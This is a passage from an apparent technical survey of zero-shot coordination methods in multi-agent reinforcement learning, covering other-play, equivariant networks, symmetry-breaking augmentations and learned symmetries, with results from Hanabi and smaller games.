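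They tested other-play in the Yokai Learning Environment, a recent alternative to Hanabi for testing zero-shot coordination. All their agents learned with independent PPO, a common method in which each agent updates its own policy in small, limited steps. Wolski and colleagues first compared three kinds of network and two entropy coefficients, and then varied other details:

- how the learner weighs immediate against delayed feedback, and how much it discounts future rewards
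- whether the learning rate stays constant or falls during training
- whether the program limits the size of its updates
- how it sets the initial weights, how many hidden layers it uses, and how it divides the data into batches

This gave 22 implementations, and Wolski and colleagues trained eight seeds of each, for 176 joint policies. They discarded the 11 implementations whose average self-play score was below 5. Among the remaining 11, agents from different seeds of the same implementation averaged 4.889 together (95% confidence interval 4.611 to 5.168), and agents from different implementations averaged 4.849 (4.755 to 4.943). Wolski and colleagues conclude that cross-play between seeds is a reasonable substitute for cross-play between implementations, at least for other-play.

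The result supports the common shortcut of testing agents from different seeds instead of different implementations, but it doesn't show that other-play avoids incompatible optima. If other-play learns to repeat in half of all runs, whatever the implementation, agents from different implementations will do just as badly together as agents from different seeds, and the two averages will agree. Wolski and colleagues report that cross-play scores tended to cluster around several values instead of spreading evenly. Several incompatible conventions would produce this pattern, but so would a few weak runs, and in one implementation three of the eight seeds were noticeably weaker than the rest.

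The interval for agents from the same implementation is also too wide to rule out a gap of a few tenths of a point. The implementations differed in many settings, but they were all variants of one program, so they varied less than implementations from separate teams would. Separate teams might also represent the task differently or make different mistakes. Discarding half of the implementations is defensible, because a designer can check self-play scores before deploying an agent, but the result then applies only to versions that learn the game well.

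Wolski and colleagues tested one environment, one learning method and one coordination method, because training a single seed took up to nine hours on a GPU. They caution that the result may not hold for other games, or for methods such as off-belief learning. One reason for this caution is that other-play's cross-play scores in the 2020 Hanabi experiment depended on the network's architecture.

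## Building known symmetries into networks and training partners

Other-play rewards an agent for treating equivalent colours alike, but the agent still has to learn this from examples. After millions of recoloured Hanabi games, its network may still respond slightly differently to red and blue. In *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Darius Muglich and four co-authors propose to remove this possibility with their method, the equivariant coordinator, which builds the symmetries into the network itself.

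### Averaging over relabelings

Let $G$ be a group of symmetries and $\psi$ a neural network that takes an input $x$ and produces one number for each action. For each symmetry $g$ in $G$, let $L_g$ relabel the input and $K_g$ relabel the actions. The symmetrized network is

$$S(\psi)(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} K_g^{-1}\, \psi(L_g x).$$

To make a decision, the agent creates a relabeled copy of its input for each symmetry $g$ and passes every copy through the same network. It then translates the outputs back into the original labels and averages them.

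Suppose a robot can go left or right around a puddle, and the group contains only the relabeling that changes nothing and the one that swaps left and right. The robot's network goes right with probability 0.9 when the puddle is on the left, but goes left with probability only 0.7 when the puddle is on the right. To remove this difference, the network's outputs for the original and swapped inputs are averaged. When the puddle is on the left, the original input gives "right" a probability of 0.9. The swapped input has the puddle on the right, and the network's 0.7 for "left" becomes 0.7 for "right" after swapping back. The average is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.8 for "left" when the puddle is on the right, so the robot avoids the puddle equally well on both sides.

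The two robots that approach each other head-on have nothing like a puddle to tell the sides apart. If one has learned "always left", its network gives the two sides probabilities of (1, 0). The output for the exchanged copy translates back into (0, 1), so the average is (½, ½). A robot that has learned "always right" ends up with the same policy. Two such robots pass safely half the time, for an average return of 0. Averaging removes the arbitrary choice, but the robots do no better with strangers than robots from a large, evenly split population did before, and they lose the return of 2 that they earned with their own partners.

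The outcome can be better if the network estimates values instead of probabilities. The Hanabi agents in these experiments used Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total reward that will follow each action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A robot whose partner always goes left would estimate 2 for left, −2 for right and 1 for slowing down. The copy with left and right exchanged gives −2, 2 and 1, so the averages are 0, 0 and 1, and the robot slows down. In a one-step game like this, each average is the expected reward for that action with a partner who is equally likely to have learned either side.

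However, averaging can only use what the network has already learned. In the lever game with nine 1-point levers and one 0.9-point lever, a self-play agent whose partner always pulls lever 1 estimates a reward of 1 for that lever and 0 for the others. Averaging over the permutations of the nine 1-point levers gives each of them an estimate of 1/9 and leaves the 0.9-point lever at 0. The symmetrized agent therefore chooses among the nine at random, even though it could have coordinated with its partner on the 0.9-point lever.

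### What the construction guarantees

The symmetrized network is equivariant whatever its weights are. To see this, relabel its input by any symmetry $h$ in $G$ and write $m = gh$ for $h$ followed by $g$:

$$
S(\psi)(L_h x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} K_g^{-1}\, \psi(L_{gh}\, x) = K_h\, \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{m \in G} K_m^{-1}\, \psi(L_m x) = K_h\, S(\psi)(x).
$$

As $g$ runs through the group, so does $m$, and relabeling the input therefore only reorders the terms. This step can fail for an arbitrary set of permutations, because relabeling could produce copies that were not in the original average.

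The proof holds however the network got its weights, so a designer can symmetrize a finished self-play policy without retraining. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* also proves that averaging leaves an equivariant network unchanged, since all its translated answers already agree. Training the symmetrized network from the start therefore doesn't rule out any equivariant policy.

The NeurIPS 2022 version contains two further results. If a symmetry in $G$ turns one policy into another, symmetrizing both gives the same policy. If one of them is also already equivariant, the two policies are identical. Muglich's team presented these results as guarantees that the method can "prevent all symmetry breaking". A later version removes a superfluous inverse from the definition of equivalent policies and omits both results. They still hold under the corrected definition, but they cover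 only the relabelings in $G$. They also show only that two policies match, and matching policies can still play badly, as with the coin-flipping robots, which crash half the time.

This symmetrizer also differs from the one Treutlein and colleagues used to analyse other-play. Theirs draws one relabeling at random and keeps it for the whole game, while the network formula gives every relabeling equal weight at every decision. A policy's other-play value may therefore differ from the return of its symmetrized network.

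Networks with a memory raise a further difficulty, because each relabelled copy of the input would update the memory differently. Muglich's team average the memories after every turn and give all the copies the result. For one kind of agent, this scored 13.62 in cross-play, against 13.32 when they kept only the memory of the copy with the original colours. They state that the network is equivariant either way. This holds for a single decision with the memory held fixed, but over a whole game only averaging ensures it, because the original-colour memory depends on which colours came up. The averaged memory is the same for a game and its recoloured version, so it cannot by itself record whether an earlier hint named red or blue. The agent has to find that in its current observation.

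### Symmetrized agents in Hanabi

Using all 120 colour permutations would take 120 passes through the network for every decision, and the number of symmetries can grow factorially with the size of a task. Muglich's team therefore used two small groups, $C_5$ and $D_{10}$. If the five colours sit at the corners of a regular pentagon, $C_5$ contains the pentagon's five rotations, and $D_{10}$ adds its five reflections.

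The guarantee is correspondingly limited, since only one in twelve colour permutations belongs to the larger group. Rotations can turn any colour into any other, so even the smaller group rules out a code in which "red" always means "play your newest card" and "blue" always means "discard it". It still allows a code such as "to point out a playable card, hint the next colour round the pentagon". Reflections reverse the direction of "next", so the larger group rules out that code too.

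In the first experiment, the team symmetrized already trained agents. They used 12 agents trained with SAD and 12 trained with SAD and other-play, all from the 2020 experiment, and 5 agents trained with off-belief learning. They also trained 10 agents with independent Q-learning, in which each agent treats its partner as part of the environment. Each pair of agents trained with the same method played 5,000 games, and a lost game scored 0.

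| | Self-play before | Cross-play before | Cross-play, $C_5$ | Cross-play, $D_{10}$ | Games lost before | Games lost, $D_{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SAD** | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.61 | 3.61 | 87.2% | 82.0% |
| **Independent Q-learning** | 23.15 | 10.53 | 13.57 | 13.62 | 39.4% | 33.3% |
| **SAD + other-play** | 23.93 | 15.32 | 16.07 | 16.48 | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| **Off-belief learning** | 24.20 | 23.77 | 23.77 | 23.89 | 0.56% | 0.22% |

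Averaging over the larger group raised cross-play scores for all four methods. The gain for off-belief learning is tiny and has a p-value of about 0.09, while the gains for the other three are statistically significant at the 1% level. Agents trained with independent Q-learning gained the most. One of them had learned to discard its first card when its partner hinted the fourth colour, and after symmetrization it responded to hints of different colours much more consistently.

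The SAD agents, which had the worst conventions, gained only about one point from symmetrizing after training and still lost more than four games in five. Adding other-play to SAD during training gained almost 13 points. If a policy acts very differently in each recoloured version of a situation, averaging its answers gives a nearly random choice, which is equivariant but useless. Symmetrizing a finished policy works best when the policy is already fairly consistent across colours, and it is a weak substitute for training without private codes.

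Muglich's team point out that the other-play agents improved too, although they had trained with all 120 permutations. They reason that averaging does not change an equivariant network, so random relabeling had not made these agents fully equivariant. This is plausible, but averaging the memory would also change an equivariant network that used its memory to keep track of particular colours.

In the second experiment, the team trained new agents with other-play restricted to one of the small groups, drawing a random permutation for each training example. They then symmetrized the agents with the same group. The ten agents that used rotations and reflections averaged 16.08 in cross-play and lost 19.7% of their games. The ten that used only rotations averaged 15.45 and lost 24.3%, while the 2020 other-play agents averaged 15.32 and lost 30.8%.

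*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* concludes that equivariant agents are better at zero-shot coordination than other-play agents, but the evidence is weak. The larger gap in score, 0.76, is about the size of its standard error. The equivariant agents also all had one ordinary layer and two recurrent layers. The 2020 other-play agents had four different network shapes, and this one was apparently the simplest and the one that coordinated best. The paper cautions that cross-play scores vary greatly with architecture, batch size and seeds. A fair comparison would give both methods the same network.

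### Equivariant policies that still clash

An equivariant network cannot choose arbitrarily between options related by its symmetries, but it can make any other arbitrary choice. In the two-stage lever game, repeating and switching are both equivariant, so the symmetrizer leaves both plans unchanged, and an agent that repeats still fails to coordinate with one that switches. Averaging over colours also cannot remove the Hanabi code in which a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card". Such codes may explain part of the remaining gap between the symmetrized other-play agents' cross-play score of 16.48 and the 23.93 they scored in self-play before the averaging.

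The appendix of *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* argues that when $G$ contains all the symmetries of the task, two designers who both train equivariant networks reach the best possible meta-equilibrium. The proof reduces the designers' objective to the other-play objective and then cites the 2020 result. It therefore relies on that result's assumption that other-play has a single best policy, which the two-stage lever game had already shown to be false in 2021.

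### Training with partners who broke symmetries differently

Equivariant networks and other-play both produce agents that avoid private codes, but an agent may still meet partners who use them, as in ad hoc teamwork. It can prepare by training as a best response to a collection of partners, though the collection may contain only a few of the possible codes. For example, an agent that has learned to drive only among people who keep left will do badly where everyone keeps right, even though the two conventions are mirror images.

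Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, use the task's symmetries to fill in the missing codes. Before each training episode, they draw a partner $\rho$ from the collection and a symmetry $\phi$ from $\Phi$, and the agent learns the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho,\,\phi}\big[XP(\phi(\pi), \rho)\big].$$

The formula relabels the agent, which has the same effect as relabeling the partner by $\phi^{-1}$. Relabeling the agent is more convenient because it takes one translation regardless of the number of teammates, and it works even when the designer can't access the partner's observations, as with a physical robot.

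The procedure resembles other-play, but the partner's weights are frozen, so the partner keeps its code instead of learning to drop it. The code is relabeled in a new way each episode, and the agent has to either work out during the game which version it is facing or play in a way that does not depend on the version.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a two-round game with ten levers, in which players earn 1 for each match and see each other's first choice. The training partners are five policies that each always pull a different lever, and the test adds policies for the other five levers. In training, an ordinary best response matches one partner in five in the first round and every partner in the second, for an average of 1.2. In the test, it matches one in ten in the first round and only the five partners it trained with in the second, for an average of 0.6. The agent trained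 with relabeled partners learns to copy whichever lever its partner pulled first, and it earns $0.1 + 1 = 1.1$ in both training and the test. It earns 0.1 less than the ordinary best response in training because it cannot rely on partners using only five of the levers.

Relabeling makes no difference if the partners treat symmetric options alike. Hammond and colleagues therefore propose checking a collection of partners before training, by measuring how much a random relabeling of one agent changes its cross-play score with another:

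$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1,\,\pi_2,\,\phi}\,\big|XP(\pi_1, \pi_2) - XP(\phi(\pi_1), \pi_2)\big|.$$

They calculated this for published Hanabi agents. It was much larger for agents trained with SAD or independent Q-learning than for those trained with other-play or off-belief learning, so they used the first two groups as training partners. For each group, they trained agents with one partner, with six, or with all but two, and tested them with the remaining partners.

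| Training partners | SAD, ordinary | SAD, relabeled | Independent Q-learning, ordinary | Independent Q-learning, relabeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One** | 8.15 | 9.12 | 11.52 | 11.84 |
| **Six** | 13.09 | 15.40 | 15.04 | 16.08 |
| **All but two** | 14.69 | 16.34 | 15.34 | 15.95 |

The averages rose in every case, most of all with six SAD partners, where the share of lost games also fell from 39% to 28%. Hammond and colleagues report that the best earlier method scored 12.47 with these partners. Part of the improvement over that method comes from their newer code, since their ordinary best response already scored 13.09. They describe the gains with a single training partner as statistically significant, but their appendix gives p-values of 0.021 for SAD and 0.187 for independent Q-learning. They also relabeled the test partners at random, so the augmented agents were tested on the kind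 of variation they had trained for.

Relabeling also helped the agents trained with six SAD partners when they played with unfamiliar other-play agents, raising their score from 15.69 to 17.72. As expected, it made no significant difference when the training partners were other-play agents (19.39 with relabeling and 19.27 without, p = 0.164).

Agents trained with relabeled SAD partners scored 3.85 with partners trained by off-belief learning, while the ordinary agents scored 4.51. Hammond and colleagues found that the agents trained with relabeled partners gave far fewer colour hints, because a colour hint can mean anything to a partner with an unknown code. Off-belief agents have no such code, but they rely on explicit hints for the colour of about 65% of the cards they play, so a partner that rarely gives colour hints leaves them without the information they need most.

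## Discovering symmetries automatically

Other-play, symmetrized networks and relabeled training partners all need a list of the task's symmetries, which the designer has so far supplied. For Hanabi, the designer can find them just by reading the rules. A program that found symmetries would make these methods usable on tasks whose symmetries nobody has worked out. The most direct approach is to search the task's description for relabelings that leave it unchanged.

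### Searching the task itself

A program can easily check whether a proposed relabeling is a symmetry by comparing each transition, observation and reward with its relabeled counterpart. Finding the symmetries is harder because there are so many candidates. In the lever game with ten levers, there are $10! \times 10!$, or about 13 trillion, ways to relabel the two players' levers, and only $9! = 362{,}880$ of them are symmetries.

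In *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked out how hard it is to find the symmetries of one-shot games given as complete payoff tables. They connected this to the well-studied graph isomorphism problem, which is to decide whether two graphs (sets of points with lines between some of them) are the same apart from the names of their points.

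Any graph can be turned into a game with the same symmetries. Each point becomes an action for both players, and the payoff depends only on whether they choose the same point, two joined points or two unjoined points. If A, B and C form a chain with B in the middle, exchanging A and C leaves every payoff unchanged, but exchanging A and B does not. A program that finds the symmetries of games can therefore find those of graphs. A game can also be turned into a graph, with points for the players, their actions and the combinations of actions, and with payoffs as labels on the lines.

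Tewolde and colleagues prove that describing all of a game's symmetries is as hard as graph isomorphism, even in two-player games with a shared payoff. The description can be short, because a few symmetries can generate the rest. In Hanabi, exchanging two colours and rotating all five generate the 120 colour permutations.

Finding the symmetries of a Dec-POMDP is at least as hard as graph isomorphism, because a one-shot game with a shared payoff is a Dec-POMDP with one state and one step. If the task can be written out in full, the problem is no harder than graph isomorphism, since a labelled graph can also represent transitions and observations.

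No known algorithm solves graph isomorphism in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the graph's size, though the best one, by László Babai, comes fairly close. Tewolde and colleagues note that most researchers expect the problem to be neither solvable in polynomial time nor NP-hard, where NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems that many believe intractable. Some work on coordination, including *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021), describes symmetry discovery as NP-hard, which is probably too strong for a task written out in full.

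A program can quickly find every symmetry that permutes one player's actions and changes nothing else. These symmetries only swap duplicate actions, though, and a partner never has to match a choice between duplicates, so they cannot cause the coordination failures that other-play is meant to prevent. Finding symmetries is also easy when each player has only a few actions, however many players there are, but it is hard when several players each have many actions.

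For a game like Hanabi, the size of the description is a bigger obstacle than the search. The deck alone has about $10^{56}$ distinguishable orders, so no program can write out the transition table. Shorter descriptions don't remove the problem. Tewolde and colleagues show that for one compact game description, finding symmetries is hard even if every player has only two actions. Muglich and colleagues also call automatic discovery potentially infeasible for large Dec-POMDPs, citing a 2008 paper by Narayanamurthy and Ravindran on the hardness of finding symmetries in Markov decision processes, the single-agent counterpart.

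### Comparing trained policies

Bullard and colleagues find symmetries by comparing finished training runs instead of searching the task. They argue that zero-shot coordination needs only the symmetries that connect optimal but incompatible policies. Training already produces such policies, because a learning process with no bias towards particular labels is as likely to reach $\phi(\pi)$ as $\pi$. The differences between runs therefore reveal these symmetries.

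Bullard and colleagues tested this idea on a communication task. A sender sees one of five goals and chooses a message, and a receiver sees the message and guesses the goal. If messages take no energy to send and all goals are equally common, every message is interchangeable with every other, and agents trained separately cannot communicate. The researchers therefore made some messages take more energy than others, as when a robot signals by moving. They also made some goals more common than others, following a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common goal appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The best code then gives the lowest-energy messages to the most common goals, and two designers can arrive at it without shared names for the messages.

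In the easier version of the task, ten messages all have different costs, so there is one best code. The harder version has 17 messages. One has the lowest cost, and the other 16 form four groups of four, with equal costs within each group. Any permutation within a group is a symmetry, which gives $24^4 = 331{,}776$ symmetries. Self-play picks one message from each group at random.

Quasi-Equivalence Discovery begins with a list that contains only the relabeling that changes nothing. It then repeats two steps:

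1. Train a set of policies with other-play, using the current list.
2. For each pair of policies $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$, search for a relabeling $\phi$ that makes $\pi_j$ behave like $\pi_i$, and add it to the list if the match is close enough.

The search minimizes

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_i}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi_i(a \mid \tau) \,\big\|\, \pi_j(\phi(a) \mid \phi(\tau))\big)\Big],$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 only if they are the same. Suppose that two senders signal the same goal with different messages from one group. Exchanging those messages makes the senders alike, so the exchange joins the list. In the next round, other-play shuffles the two messages, and the receiver has to learn that they mean the same thing. The process stops when agents score almost as well with strangers as with their own partners.

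The table gives the average probability that the receiver assigned to the correct goal, over ten pairs of agents. A receiver that always guessed the most common goal would score 0.44.

| | Different costs, own partner | Different costs, stranger | Equal-cost groups, own partner | Equal-cost groups, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| **Self-play, best runs only** | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
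| **Other-play, true symmetries** | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| **Quasi-Equivalence Discovery** | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The method matched other-play with the true symmetries in both versions. The second row shows two causes of failure in self-play. When every message has its own cost, self-play agents fail with strangers only because some runs get stuck on a poor code, and keeping the best tenth of the runs solves the problem. When messages within a group have the same cost, even agents from the best runs often misunderstand each other. If the most common goal is always communicated correctly and each of the others is communicated correctly one time in four, the score should be about $0.44 + 0.56/4 = 0.58$, close to the 0.57 that Bullard and colleagues measured.

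The task has to provide something to coordinate on. When Bullard and colleagues removed the penalty for sending messages, the method's score with partners it hadn't trained with fell from 0.93 to 0.27. When they made all goals equally common, it fell to 0.20, the same as guessing.

Bullard and colleagues acknowledge that poor runs can undermine the method. Suppose one run gives a common goal a low-cost message and another gives it a high-cost one. The relabeling that matches the two runs would treat low-cost and high-cost messages as interchangeable, and other-play would then train the agents to ignore the costs they need for coordination. Bullard and colleagues avoided this by keeping only near-optimal runs. Their experiments were also very small, with one message per episode, networks without hidden layers and exact gradients.

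### Symmetries of the optimal policies

Quasi-Equivalence Discovery never checks a relabeling against the rules of the task, so it might accept one that only appears to be a symmetry based on the policies the method compares. Muglich and colleagues treat the lack of such a check as an advantage. They define expected-return symmetries as relabelings that turn optimal policies into other optimal policies, whether or not they preserve the task's rules.

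The definition uses policies that try every action but prefer better ones. Let $Q^i_\pi(\tau^i, a)$ be the return that agent $i$ can expect if it takes action $a$ after history $\tau^i$ and everyone then follows $\pi$. A joint policy is Boltzmann exploratory, with temperature $\alpha > 0$, if

$$\pi^i(a \mid \tau^i) = \frac{\exp\big(Q^i_\pi(\tau^i, a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q^i_\pi(\tau^i, a')/\alpha\big)}$$

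for every agent, history and action. An action with a higher expected return is always more likely, and the preference is sharper when $\alpha$ is small. Let $\Pi^\alpha_*$ be the set of these policies that have the highest self-play return. The expected-return symmetries are

$$\Phi^{ER} = \{\phi : \phi(\pi) \in \Pi^\alpha_* \text{ for every } \pi \in \Pi^\alpha_*\},$$

where $\phi$ can be any combination of bijections on states, actions and observations.

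Reinforcement learning commonly produces such policies, because many algorithms add a bonus for random choices. At each history they maximize $\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a) + \alpha H(\pi)$, where $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a)$ is the entropy, a measure of how random the choice is. If $Q$ is held fixed, the best choice satisfies

$$Q(a) - \alpha\big(\log \pi(a) + 1\big) + \lambda = 0,$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. So $\log \pi(a)$ is $Q(a)/\alpha$ plus a constant, which is the formula above. The temperature is therefore the same number as the entropy coefficient in training.

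Every true symmetry of the task is an expected-return symmetry, since it preserves both the team's return and the expected return of each action. The expected-return symmetries also form a group. Applying two of them in succession still turns optimal policies into optimal ones. Muglich and colleagues show that each has an inverse by using the fact that there are finitely many relabelings. Repeating any one of them enough times therefore leads back to the starting point, and repeating it one time fewer gives its inverse.

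### Two codes for one pet

The conference version by Muglich and colleagues illustrates the idea with a game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which it is. Alice can turn a light on for 0.01 points, leave it off for 0 points, end the game for 1 point, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Bob gets 10 points for correctly guessing "cat", 11 for correctly guessing "dog" and −10 for a wrong guess, or he can end the game for 0.5 points.

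Self-play finds one of two codes, "light on means dog" or "light on means cat". If both pets are equally likely, each code earns 10.505 on average. Two agents with different codes always guess wrong and earn about −10, so agents from separate runs average roughly 0.26 in a large population split evenly between the codes. Other-play with the true symmetries doesn't help, because the game's only symmetry is the relabeling that changes nothing. Rewards differ between cats and dogs, and between the light being on and off, so neither pair of names can be swapped.

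However, exchanging "on" and "off" turns one optimal code into the other. If other-play treats this exchange as a symmetry, Alice can't rely on the light, and her best remaining option is to remove the barrier and earn $10.5 - 5 = 5.5$. Muglich and colleagues report that agents who learned the relabelings themselves avoided the clash between codes. Agents trained by modeling less sophisticated partners ended the game for 1 point.

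The same game shows why the definition needs Boltzmann exploration. If the optimal policies never took poor actions, a relabeling could rearrange those actions without lowering the return, and it would still count as a symmetry. Occasional random moves that make all poor actions equally likely would not prevent this, because Alice would end the game as often as she removed the barrier, and swapping the two actions would change nothing. A Boltzmann policy removes the barrier more often, because doing so leads to a return of 5 or 6, depending on the pet, while ending the game earns 1. Swapping the actions therefore lowers the team's return.

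Boltzmann exploration makes the definition strict, though, and the light exchange fails it. Turning the light on earns an extra 0.01, so Alice is slightly more certain when her code uses "on" for the pet in front of her than when it uses "off", and the two optimal policies are not exact mirror images. The current version of the paper replaces this game with one in which the exchange works exactly.

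In the new game, two players each choose action 0 or action 1. If both choose 0, they earn a reward of 1 immediately. If both choose 1, they first move to a different state, where they earn 1. If they choose differently, they earn nothing. Swapping the actions is not a symmetry of the task, because it turns an immediate reward into a delayed one.

Let each player choose 0 with probability $x$. Action 0 is then worth $x$ and action 1 is worth $1-x$, so a Boltzmann exploratory policy must satisfy

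$$x = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(2x-1)/\alpha\big)}.$$

If $\alpha$ is less than ½, this equation has three solutions. At $\alpha = ¼$, they are about 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98. The return is $x^2 + (1-x)^2$, which is about 0.96 for the outer solutions and 0.5 for the middle one. The outer solutions are therefore optimal, and swapping the actions turns one into the other.

This game proves that expected-return symmetries exist beyond the true ones, but it also shows that using them can lower scores. If other-play includes the exchange, every policy scores ½, since the partner is equally likely to choose either action. The players can tell the actions apart without names, though, because only one gives an immediate reward. Two designers who agreed to prefer earlier rewards would score 1. In the pet game, they could pair the higher-reward light setting with the higher-reward pet and score 10.505 every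 time. Muglich and colleagues call 5.5 the best that independent rational agents can do there, which is true only if such agreements are not allowed. Treutlein and colleagues faced the same question about tie-breaking rules. Pairing the light with the dog is as arbitrary as the rules they objected to, but a preference for earlier rewards seems closer to the high-level ideas they would let designers share.

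### What makes a good group of relabelings

If designers may use relabelings that aren't true symmetries, they need a way to choose among them. Muglich and colleagues propose two criteria for a group $\Phi$ of relabelings, both about the classes of policies that the relabelings turn into one another.

The first criterion for a symmetry group is diversity, meaning that the equivalence class of an optimal other-play policy should contain the kinds of partner the agent might meet. A group containing only the identity relabeling fails this criterion completely, because each policy is alone in its class.

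The second is optimality, meaning that every policy in the class should be good. Agents gain nothing from learning to cooperate with a partner that no sensible designer would train. If the group could turn any policy into any other, the class would be as diverse as possible, but other-play would train agents mostly with incompetent partners.

When a group fully meets the optimality criterion, the highest other-play value is at least as high as the average cross-play return between agents trained separately with that group. The two are equal only if all optimal policies belong to one class. They differ in the two-stage lever game because repeating and switching belong to different classes.

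Designers could cheat while satisfying both criteria by choosing one optimal policy and admitting to the group only the changes that leave it alone. That policy's class would then have a single member, and other-play would always select it. Muglich and colleagues rule this out because designers would have to tailor the group to one task. They argue that expected-return symmetries are a good general choice, with more diversity than the true symmetries and only a modest loss of optimality. This loss occurs because the definition requires the symmetries to keep self-play-optimal policies optimal, while an optimal other-play policy may be quite different.

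### Learning the relabelings

Muglich and colleagues learn expected-return symmetries by reinforcement learning. They first train a pool $\Pi'$ of self-play policies and freeze it, then look for relabelings that let these policies keep scoring well. The simplest objective is

$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \Pi'}\big[J(\phi(\pi))\big].$$

The policies in the pool are already close to optimal, so no relabeling can raise their return much, and a relabeling that maximizes their return nearly preserves it. The relabeling of states can stay fixed because the policies do not take states as input.

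Learning the relabelings of actions and observations together would be hard, so Muglich and colleagues first choose two actions to swap, then train a neural network to relabel the observations to match. If the swapped actions are the hints "red" and "blue", for instance, the network should learn to swap red and blue cards wherever they appear in the observation. They repeat this for many swaps and keep the relabelings with the highest returns.

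An agent with $n$ actions has $n(n-1)/2$ possible swaps of two actions, which is 190 for the 20 actions of two-player Hanabi. Choosing a swap for each player separately would give $190^2 = 36{,}100$ combinations. Muglich and colleagues use the same swap for both players and try 64 of the 190 at random. Only 10 of the 190 swap two colour hints and can therefore belong to a true symmetry, so a random sample of 64 would contain three or four of them on average. Most of the relabelings the method keeps are probably not true symmetries.

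Their next objective encourages the learned relabelings to behave like a group:

$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\lambda_1)\,J(\phi(\pi)) + \lambda_1\, J\big(\phi_i(\phi(\phi_j(\pi)))\big)\Big] - \lambda_2\, \mathbb{E}_o\big[d(o, \phi(\phi(o)))^2\big].$$

Here $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ come from an earlier set learned with the simple objective, and $d$ measures the distance between two observations. The $\lambda_1$ term rewards a relabeling that still works in combination with others. The $\lambda_2$ term penalizes a relabeling if applying it twice does not restore the original observation.

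Muglich and colleagues tested these relabelings on six Hanabi policies that were not used to learn them. Policies like these average about 24.04. The six averaged 23.32 after one relabeling, 22.16 after two in succession and 20.94 after three. Relabelings from the simple objective did worse, scoring 22.88, 21.10 and 20.36. The extra terms also cut the error in undoing a relabeling from 31.4% to 16.7%. Applying a true symmetry any number of times would not lower the score, so the learned relabelings only roughly form a group.

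The last objective drops the assumption that a relabeling exchanges two actions. It takes two policies from the pool and looks for a relabeling that lets them cooperate:

$$\max_\phi \; XP(\pi_i, \phi(\pi_j)).$$

If an expected-return symmetry connects the two policies, the maximum is $J(\pi_i)$. This method resembles Bullard and colleagues' Quasi-Equivalence Discovery, but it compares how well two policies score together rather than how similarly they behave. It works only if some relabeling connects policies in the pool.

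Muglich and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first symmetry-based method to improve zero-shot coordination without advance information about the environment. Quasi-Equivalence Discovery arguably did this in 2021, though only in a small communication task.

### Tests in small games and in Hanabi

In each experiment, every simulated designer works alone. The designer trains a pool of self-play policies, learns a set of relabelings from it, trains several agents with other-play on those relabelings, and enters the one with the highest return in cross-play.

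The three-lever game tests whether the method can find known symmetries. Its expected-return symmetries are the six permutations of the levers. Each of five designers trained 20 self-play policies, then tried every combination of action and observation permutations for the two players and kept the best six. All five found exactly the six true symmetries. Larger tasks do not allow such a complete search.

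The test with the two-action game is weaker. The learner's only options were to swap the actions or leave them alone, and both preserve the return. Muglich and colleagues therefore added a small bias against leaving them alone, and the learner learned the swap.

In Hanabi, they compared three populations of five agents, all trained with independent PPO (IPPO), the method Wolski and colleagues used. One population used ordinary self-play, one used other-play with all 120 colour permutations, and one used other-play with 11 learned relabelings per designer.

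| | Self-play | Mean cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IPPO** | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| **IPPO + other-play, 120 true symmetries** | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| **IPPO + other-play, 11 learned relabelings** | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

The agents with learned relabelings lost only 0.3 points in self-play and gained more than 17 in cross-play. They also did far better than agents that had the complete list of true symmetries. This supports the idea that most of the remaining failures in Hanabi come from conventions that treat all colours alike. Averaging the trained policies over relabelings, as a symmetrizer does, changed the medians by less than 2 points.

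Muglich and colleagues also checked the optimality criterion. Agents trained with the learned relabelings had an other-play value of 23.59, and relabeled versions of the same agents had 23.34, so the relabelings turned good policies into others that were nearly as good.

The size of the advantage depends on a weak baseline. In the 2020 experiment, other-play with the same 120 permutations scored 15.32, and 22.07 with the auxiliary task. Those agents used a different learning algorithm and different networks, so the scores are not directly comparable, but other-play with the true symmetries can clearly do better than the baseline's 8.61. Forkel and colleagues scored 24.45 using IPPO with no symmetries.

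The method also requires a lot of computation. In the second stage, learning each Hanabi relabeling took 2.25 billion steps of play, so trying 64 of them took 144 billion steps before other-play training began.

It isn't clear why the learned relabelings work so well. The best agent trained with them used rank hints to tell its partner to play the fifth card, and did so more consistently than the best agent trained with the true symmetries. It was relying on a convention, as the Rainbow agents did, and it cooperated well because agents from other runs had learned the same convention. The relabelings may have made other conventions unreliable. They may also have helped just by making partners less predictable, since each relabeling makes a policy play somewhat worse. The experiments did not compare the learned relabelings with random disturbances of similar size, which would help to separate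 these explanations.

Two designers who learn their own relabelings from different pools also end up with different lists, so they optimize slightly different objectives. They would optimize the same objective if they both used other-play with the true symmetries of Hanabi. The cross-play score of 21.64 includes the effect of this disagreement, which makes it more impressive, but Muglich and colleagues don't report how much the lists overlapped.

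### The fall in OvercookedV2
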